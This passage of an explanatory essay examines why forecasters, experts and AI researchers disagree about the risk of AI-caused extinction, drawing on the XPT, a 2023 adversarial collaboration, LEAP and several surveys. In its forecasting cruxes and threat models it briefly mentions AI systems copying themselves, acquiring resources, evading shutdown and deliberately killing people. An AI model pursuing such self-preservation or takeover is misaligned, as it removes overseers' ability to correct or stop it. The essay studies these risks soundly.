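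The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers to the same question from 1,321 AI researchers varied far more. The middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

The models' close agreement would be more impressive if they had reached their answers independently. Kauk thinks they were probably repeating what people had written, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Models that learn from much of the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 would be about as informative as averaging two independent ones. AIRO's models may also be repeating published estimates, since they can look them up while researching a question.

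Two findings don't fit the idea that models simply repeat published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning left a model's best estimate roughly unchanged but raised the upper end of its range. Kauk suggests that capable models' estimates may have begun to reflect some information the models have about their own abilities, but the pattern could also come from differences in training data or in how companies train models to behave. Newer models' estimates are closer to each other than older models' are, which could likewise come from better understanding or more shared text. Kauk proposes removing published estimates from a model's training data and checking whether its estimate is still about 10%.

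## Is it method that keeps the two sides apart?

Track records can't yet show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, but people who disagree can still try to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought forecasters and specialists together to try this, first for four months and then, with a smaller group, for eight weeks. Both times the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. They wrote down their reasons at length, so we can ask whether they disagreed about AI or about what counts as evidence.

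### Four months of argument

The first attempt was the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together 89 specialists who had studied AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers and 80 superforecasters with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants worked alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded accuracy, using reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future, and gave prizes for good explanations.

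The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's forecasts.

Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain some of the gap. In a separate survey, superforecasters gave extinction by AI a 0.225% chance, and 1% if they assumed powerful AI would arrive by 2070. That is more than four times as high, but still a third of the experts' 3%.

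The XPT's participants could disagree for months without anyone being irrational, because they had no reason to share a prior. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that does require agreement, but it applies to rational Bayesians who start with identical priors, know each other's current probabilities and know that everyone else is rational. They must all end up with the same probability. If you are as rational as I am and started with the same prior, I can infer from your different number that you have seen evidence I haven't.

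Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon show they were wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The extreme forecasts also fit a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable. The overestimates are harder to explain this way, and may come from spending time mostly with other worried people.

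Some critics thought the participants hadn't engaged enough. Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. One participant, Peter McCluskey, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he was unprepared for intelligent people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype.

### Eight weeks with 22 people

The institute tested this objection in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers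 who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

The sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned outside specialists in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

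The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
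| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' estimates moved slightly closer but never overlapped, and little of that movement came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

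To reach 20%, a sceptic at 0.12% would have to raise their odds from about 0.0012 to 0.25. That takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, equivalent to nearly eight independent findings that are each twice as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A concerned participant at 20% would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to reach 0.12%.

Scholars in other fields rarely convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such collaborations. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated. All of them had finished their projects, so the survey probably makes adversarial collaboration look more effective than it is. Many of them also had new studies to argue over, while the people arguing about AI had only each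 other's reasoning and the news.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different outlooks on matters well beyond AI.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, the organisers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics argued that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for AI risk rests on theory. Concerned participants attributed much the same arguments to them. When sceptics gave the case for concern, they said that AI is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to align it, and that companies have reasons to rush.

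Sceptics often listed caution as one of the best arguments for concern, on the grounds that we should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely, but concerned participants rarely did. Caution is a reason to act on a small risk, not to think the risk is large, so a sceptic could accept this argument completely and still put the risk at 0.12%. Many sceptics thought their own figures were worryingly high, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

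Someone can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and a few participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. But the sceptics had already spent weeks reading and discussing, and it is hard to believe that a few more weeks would have multiplied their odds by 208.

### Would news by 2030 settle it?

The two sides might have understood each other but expected different things to happen over the next few years. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was to happen, usually by 2030, and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it did. Together, these answers and a participant's original estimate of the risk imply how likely they think a catastrophe is if the event doesn't happen.

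Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. She must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%. A question is a good crux for Alice if she doesn't already know the answer and learning it would change her estimate substantially. When two people disagree, a good crux is a question whose answer should bring their estimates closer together.

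The best crux for the two groups was about METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Here is how the answer would affect two participants, whom the organisers call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points | Gap on a logarithmic measure |
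|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |
| **Expected gap after the answer** | | | **21.7** | **1.074** |

Blake gave a 15% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The organisers combined the two forecasts into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, 4.6% smaller than before.

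The organisers' own figure is 5.35%, because they used the logarithmic measure. They preferred it because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The measure adds up how much each person would expect to gain in logarithmic score by switching to the other's forecast, if the other were right. For two forecasts p and q, this equals (p − q) × (ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] − ln[q ÷ (1 − q)]).

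By either measure, the best crux would close only about 5% of the gap. If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but Yael's estimate would rise much more, widening the gap. They can expect to end up closer only because testers probably won't find the abilities, which would reassure Yael a little.

Carlsmith's rule about rising estimates also implies that someone who starts at 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect any single question to move them far. Several surprises together might move people much further, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

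The report gives a hypothetical example of a disagreement purely about what will happen by 2030. One person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 40%, but both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would close about 99% of the gap. The participants had no crux like this. If testers found a model that could replicate and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% and the median concerned participant's would be 25%.

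The two sides could agree on an alarming fact about AI and still give risk probabilities that differ by a factor of 25. We would expect this if they disagree about method, but there are other possible reasons. People who agree that an AI system can copy itself may still disagree about whether it would want to kill anyone, or whether it could.

Progress in AI's abilities also mattered less than one might expect. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would be solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI was solving famous ones by 2026, but the median participant on each side had expected such news to change their estimate of AI risk only slightly.

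These conditional estimates are fragile. The organisers asked people how likely they would think catastrophe was if AI caused two separate events by 2030 that killed large and growing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median estimate was 37% when they had about ten minutes to answer, well above their usual 25%, but 17% when they spent about an hour on nearly the same question. People also mispredicted their own reactions. Concerned participants often didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of how society was responding to AI.

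### What they expected after 2030

The two groups agreed more about the long-term future than their estimates of catastrophe suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years.

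But they disagreed about how quickly AI would gain power. The organisers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might find powerful AI too expensive or choose not to use it widely.

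They also disagreed about what AI would want. Concerned participants tended to believe in instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Sceptics thought this was possible but that nobody had shown it was likely. They also pointed out that deception and violence are costly, so an AI system might find easier ways to get what it wants. The groups' median estimates for three routes to extinction by 2100 reflect this:

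| How AI would cause extinction | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI does it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to do it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The disagreement is much larger when nobody intends AI to cause harm. If sceptics discounted every unprecedented disaster by the same amount, the three ratios should be similar, so the difference suggests that beliefs about AI itself matter a lot. Standards of evidence could still contribute. People have misused weapons throughout history, but no AI system has killed large numbers of people in pursuit of its own goals, so someone who wants demonstrations would discount that possibility more.

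The two sides were also far apart on a question that didn't depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

Even some apparent disagreements about AI did not correspond to estimates of risk. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. But ten participants said such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight said a lower risk and four saw no difference. In each group, some thought the growth would mean that AI was dangerously powerful, and others thought it would mean that people had learned to control it.

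### Theory and demonstrations

The explanation closest to method is that the two groups trusted different kinds of reasoning. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things. One sceptic, whom the organisers call Gus, distrusted thought experiments after discussing many of them at college.

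The groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden end to humanity was improbable. Concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and thought our prospects were poor once AI became much more capable than we are. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants applied it to the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter.

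The same difference affected which steps they counted. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. As with Carlsmith's six steps, the choice of list can raise or lower the probability estimate.

The two sides disagreed about what evidence should count and how much, which Bayes' theorem can represent as a difference in likelihood ratios. All 22 participants gave probabilities for an event that had never happened, so none of them thought such numbers were meaningless. Their disagreement therefore isn't the dispute between the degree-of-belief view and the frequency view in its basic form.

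Suppose two people both put the probability that AI will destroy humanity at 1%, and then hear the same long, persuasive argument that it will. Both think someone could make an equally persuasive argument about 90% of the technologies that would destroy humanity. The first thinks someone could also make one about 30% of the technologies that wouldn't, while the second thinks the figure is only 3%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 for the first person, who ends up at about 3%, and 30 for the second, who ends up at about 23%.

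Two people who start with the same number can therefore end up far apart if they trust long arguments to different degrees. In this example, their odds end up differing by a factor of ten. The odds in the collaboration differ by a factor of 208, so something else would have to contribute another factor of about 21, such as starting from slow change rather than from extinct animals.

Collecting past long arguments about new technologies and counting how many turned out to be right could partly test how far to trust such arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute lists two related open questions: whether the same people would trust theory in debates on other subjects, and whether people who trust theory forecast better or worse. Until these are answered, we can't tell whether participants had a general rule about evidence or adopted one that suited their views on AI.

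The groups also trusted different people. For each, the most informative event by 2030 would be a change of mind among people like themselves. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. If the median XPT superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.4% to at least 5%, the median sceptic's would rise to 1%.

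This fits the track-record view, because superforecasters earned their reputations by scoring well. But nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters themselves, so they may just trust people who think as they do. The organisers think that if people whose reasoning they trusted changed their minds, participants would mostly take it as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, rather than simply follow the crowd.

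This explanation has weaker support than the others. The organisers drew it from discussions and survey answers, and did not measure each participant's standards of evidence before asking for an estimate. The earlier example of the engineer and the economist showed a flaw in their argument that, if the groups disagreed only about facts, learning a new fact should change people's minds.

### What people argue about in public

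*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead looks for the source of disagreement in what people say when nobody has asked them to resolve it. The study used language models to analyse the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, in which many prominent AI researchers and executives appear. The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, broke the argument for each into separate claims, and compared optimists with pessimists.

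In 7,526 pairs, the two conclusions couldn't both be true. The models looked for the claims on which each pair parted ways, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another were resolved. The table compares the types of root disagreement with the types of claim that speakers made:

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: how one thing leads to another | 40.1% | 28.6% |
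| Forecast: what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative: what is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Few of the disagreements were about definitions. Speakers spent a lot of time on current facts but disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. Pessimists tended to see powerful AI as something that emerges in ways its makers can't foresee, while optimists tended to see it as something people design and can improve gradually. Koçak and colleagues conclude that disagreement about existential risk is mainly about how AI works and what it will do, and much less about values.

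That seems to count against method as an explanation, but the models had no category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence, so they had to put any they found in another category. For example, when comparing LeCun with Yampolskiy, they labelled as "factual" a disagreement over whether the history of people developing countermeasures to new technologies is relevant to a disaster with no second chance. But the two men disagree about whether that history is the right reference class, which they could do even if they agreed on what happened.

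Koçak and colleagues also cite as support the adversarial collaboration, which also found that causal beliefs and forecasts matter more than moral conflict. But its organisers also thought that the groups disagreed about which kinds of evidence to trust. The podcast analysis shows which claims people disagree about, but not why they came to believe them. If someone gave a low forecast because they distrust long arguments, the analysis would count only the forecast. Rerunning the analysis with a category for standards of evidence would help show how much it missed.

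### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Some people worried about AI risk think sceptics just haven't learned enough about AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics. They tended to fall into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence.

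People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. It is also unclear whether familiarity leads to concern or the reverse, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks.

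Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, three with warnings about future technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Those who read the warnings did not clearly change their views more than the others. A short reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. The 2023 sceptics are a stronger counterexample. They had read Karnofsky and could explain the main arguments, but their median estimate was still 0.12%.

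The people who answered the survey may also be unrepresentative. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, so their familiarity with its vocabulary isn't surprising.

### Who took part

Recruitment matters even more in the institute's two projects. In the XPT, 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists who stayed may have been the most interested in catastrophes. For the 2023 project, the organisers deliberately chose people with very different estimates. Most of the sceptics had done well in forecasting tournaments, while staff at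 a funder of AI safety research had suggested or approved many of the concerned participants.

This makes it hard to separate the effect of method from the effect of belonging to a community. Suppose trust in long theoretical arguments has no effect on anyone's estimate of AI risk. In one community, 80% of people trust such arguments and everyone gives a high estimate for other reasons. In another, 20% trust them and everyone gives a low estimate. A researcher who recruits equally from both will find a correlation of 0.6 between trusting theory and giving a high estimate, even though neither causes the other.

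Comparing people within each community would help, since the correlation in this example disappears there, but 11 people are far too few. Even with all 22, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.42 before a standard test could distinguish it from chance. Several concerned participants had strong public records on short-term forecasts, which suggests that good forecasters don't always give low estimates of AI risk.

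Personality is another possible explanation. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so the Forecasting Research Institute suggests they may be more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. However, nobody tested the participants' personalities. Superforecasters already enjoy spending hours on forecasting questions, so the sceptics' diligence may explain why they joined the project but not why their estimates were low.

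A better test would separate method from community. Researchers could recruit superforecasters who are very worried about AI and alignment researchers who aren't, and measure how much each person trusts theoretical arguments on unrelated subjects before asking about AI. They could also randomly assign newcomers to learn either to start from reference classes or to work through causal arguments, then give everyone the same facts about AI. If the two groups then gave very different estimates of the risk, the method they had learned would be the likely reason.

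## How much of the gap comes from the way the question is asked?

The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's two projects all answered the same questions, but people who compare public p(doom) figures usually can't be sure the figures are for the same outcome. For example, Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% are for different outcomes, and only Hubinger's has a deadline. Some surveys count a large financial loss as a catastrophe. Two people can therefore publish very different numbers without disagreeing about AI.

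### How bad does it have to be?

Some of the most alarming recent figures come from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see the group's answers, and then answer again. The 272 experts judged 24 areas of risk, from discrimination to weapons, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions.

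A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. An event could therefore qualify without killing anyone. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000 worldwide. Americans lost nearly $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025, according to the FBI, so the financial threshold equals about five years of losses at that rate.

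The 18 figures are hard to combine into one. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. But the risks overlap a good deal, since AI systems with dangerous capabilities are worrying partly because people could use them for weapons and cyberattacks.

The answer format may also have raised the numbers. The experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and may have been reluctant to leave any level at zero. MIT then reported the mean, which a few worried experts can pull up. If nine experts in ten gave catastrophic harm 1% and the tenth gave it 50%, the mean would be 5.9%. This might help explain why all 24 areas, including AI that works less well for some social groups than for others, stayed above 5% even when the experts assumed sensible precautions.

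The Forecasting Research Institute used different thresholds in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers from May and June 2026. The table compares the median LEAP expert's estimates with MIT's.

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | If AI progress is slow | No assumption about progress | If AI progress is rapid |
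|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT: over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or similar intangible harm | 2030 | – | at least 10% for each of 18 risks | – |
| LEAP: at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | – | 62% | – |
| LEAP: over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.08% | – | 1% |
| LEAP: the same | 2050 | 1% | – | 5% |
| LEAP: the same | 2100 | 2% | – | 10% |

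The LEAP experts' medians range from 0.08% to 62%, and a newspaper could truthfully report either number as the risk of an AI disaster. The two numbers differ by a factor of 775, which is larger than the gap between the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, even though both come from one panel in one survey.

But the definitions don't explain the whole gap. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller disaster, any event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives about 16%. MIT's experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance, even though their threshold for deaths was much higher and their deadline slightly earlier. Either the intangible harms account for most of MIT's figures, or the two groups of experts really differ, or the five boxes and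 the use of means inflated one set of answers.

A lower threshold can also reverse the usual order of the groups. The median superforecaster in LEAP gave the smaller disaster a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62% and the public's 35%. So superforecasters don't give low probabilities to every kind of AI disaster. Like the experts, they expected critical infrastructure to fail or attackers to break into computer systems, and forecasters can reason from many near misses of these kinds.

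The XPT's medians suggest that the AI experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly over whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and less over whether a catastrophe would end in extinction. The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' (3% against 0.38%), and their figure for a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was 5.6 times as high (12% against 2.13%). Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives the implied chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, which was about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

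### A share of votes or a probability?

In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario. Two people who agreed on the risk in each scenario could therefore still differ by a factor of up to five in their overall estimates if they expected different rates of progress.

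To combine the conditional figures, a reader needs to know how likely each scenario is. In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. It got these figures by asking experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in December 2030 that each scenario came closest to reality, not how likely each scenario was.

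Expecting a candidate to win 55% of the vote is very different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 5% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then expect 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". An expert who gave rapid progress a 23% chance and expected the whole panel to judge correctly would give the same answer.

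Readers, including titotal, pointed out the problem, and the institute soon corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake would have affected risk estimates. If rapid progress carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a 23% chance of it adds 2.3 percentage points to the total risk, while a 5% chance adds half a point.

### A thousand years

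In the 2023 collaboration, the groups that were furthest apart on this century nearly agreed about the next thousand years. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a question about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included human extinction and cases where AI caused the population to fall by at least half and wellbeing to fall sharply. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

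The participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2100, so we can see roughly how much of this is due to the wider definition and how much to the longer horizon.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
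| Extinction, or at least half the population lost and wellbeing much lower, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Asking about the death of most people instead of nearly all of them cuts the ratio by a factor of about five. Also extending the deadline and slightly widening the definition cuts it by a further factor of 24.

Long horizons make two estimates look more alike, because neither can go above 100%. If one person estimates a steady risk of 0.5% a year and another estimates 5% a year, their figures for the next decade are about 5% and 40%. Over a thousand years, both are above 99%. Near-agreement over a long horizon can hide a large disagreement about how dangerous AI is in any given year.

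If we treat the last two rows as the same outcome, the concerned group in the collaboration put most of the danger before 2100. If humanity gets through this century, their figures imply a risk of about 12% over the following nine centuries, while the sceptics' figures imply about 29%. So the sceptics seem to have been more worried than the concerned group about what happens after 2100, which fits their median guess that AI would not replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450.

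The sceptics' answer of 30% to the question about the year 3000 counts against the simple explanation that their low numbers elsewhere come from refusing on principle to give a high probability to an unprecedented disaster. But they may have taken less care over that question, where even the evidence they usually relied on would be of little use.

### One survey, several wordings

Journalists most often quote 5%, the median AI researcher's estimate. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading venues, and randomly assigned them to different versions of the question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

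| Version | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median for the last version is twice as high as for the more general one, although it should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. A difference this large between the means would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, and Grace and colleagues found the same two medians in 2022, when they asked a smaller sample both versions. The error resembles the one people made about Linda the bank teller. A specific story is easier to imagine than a general one, and so seems more probable.

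The 100-year deadline made little difference. Most researchers may think that if AI kills everyone, it will do so fairly soon, or they may not have thought much about the deadline.

Nearly everyone in the survey also answered a broader question. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, little more than half of what researchers gave when asked about extinction alone, even though the assumption and the wider wording should both have raised it. Having to leave room for good outcomes seems to have lowered the estimate.

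Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify. Researchers also predicted later dates when asked for the probability by a fixed year than when asked for the year that matched a fixed probability. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away by the first method and 17 by the second.

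All of this is good reason to distrust the exact figure of 5%, but it doesn't explain why researchers disagree. Everyone who answered the first version of the extinction question read the same words, yet the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Across all three versions, differences in wording account for only about 0.6% of the variation in answers. That calculation uses percentage points, so it treats the difference between 0.001% and 1% as trivial. Still, there is no sign that researchers who answered 0% understood the question differently from those who answered 70%.

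Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people with strong views on AI risk may have been more willing to reply. That could shift the median, but it can't produce disagreement among those who answered.

### Percentages or odds

The largest effect of wording comes from an experiment with the public that accompanied the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These were close to the tournament's figures. The institute then asked people from the same sample again in a different way.

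This time they saw about ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

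Nothing people learned about AI between the two surveys could justify such a change, but it is less clear which answer is better. Rodriguez and Harris include a small demonstration in which the examples helped. When Karger asked how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

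But examples can also pull people's answers towards the numbers shown. When the institute removed the rarest examples and repeated the survey, several people chose the lowest probability still listed. They apparently wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and took the number from the page. 1 in 15 million is also hard to defend as an estimate of extinction from all causes. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which gives it roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out over the same period. Humans' numbers and adaptability make them less vulnerable than most mammals, but nuclear weapons add to their risk.

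According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but tend to overestimate it when asked to think about it. This may have affected both answers, and "2%" and "1 in 30 million" could both be ways of saying that AI probably won't kill everyone.

The experiment changed the examples and the format at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results suggested separating them by giving some people rare examples as percentages and others common examples as odds. Results can differ even between surveys that use only percentages. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of about 15% among Americans for extinction by AI by 2100, more than seven times the college graduates' 2%, although the most common answer in its survey was about 1%.

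### The same question for everyone

Differences in thresholds, deadlines and assumptions could account for most of the gap between an alarming headline and a reassuring one. They can account for very little of the gap within the XPT or the 2023 collaboration, because the participants had the same definitions and spent weeks discussing them. The two sides' medians still differed by a factor of about eight in the XPT and 167 in the collaboration.

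In the XPT, the answer format is the one part of the question that might still matter. Everyone used the same format, but it may not have affected everyone equally. An employee of the institute, commenting personally on the announcement, expected the format to matter less for participants than for the public, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues make a similar guess about AI researchers. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters.

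A smaller effect than the 600,000-fold drop in the public's estimates could still remove almost all of the gap between superforecasters and experts. One reader imagined that asking for odds and giving examples might lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. The XPT's medians would then be 0.00038% for superforecasters and 0.0003% for experts.

Weak evidence suggests that some people just use bigger numbers than others. XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Karger thinks this may reflect a real belief that the world is fragile, or that AI would make the other dangers worse. But a habit of writing 1% where someone else would write 0.01% would produce the same pattern. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking the participants to estimate rare risks with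 known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or stings, and checking whether those who gave high figures for AI also overestimated the known risks.

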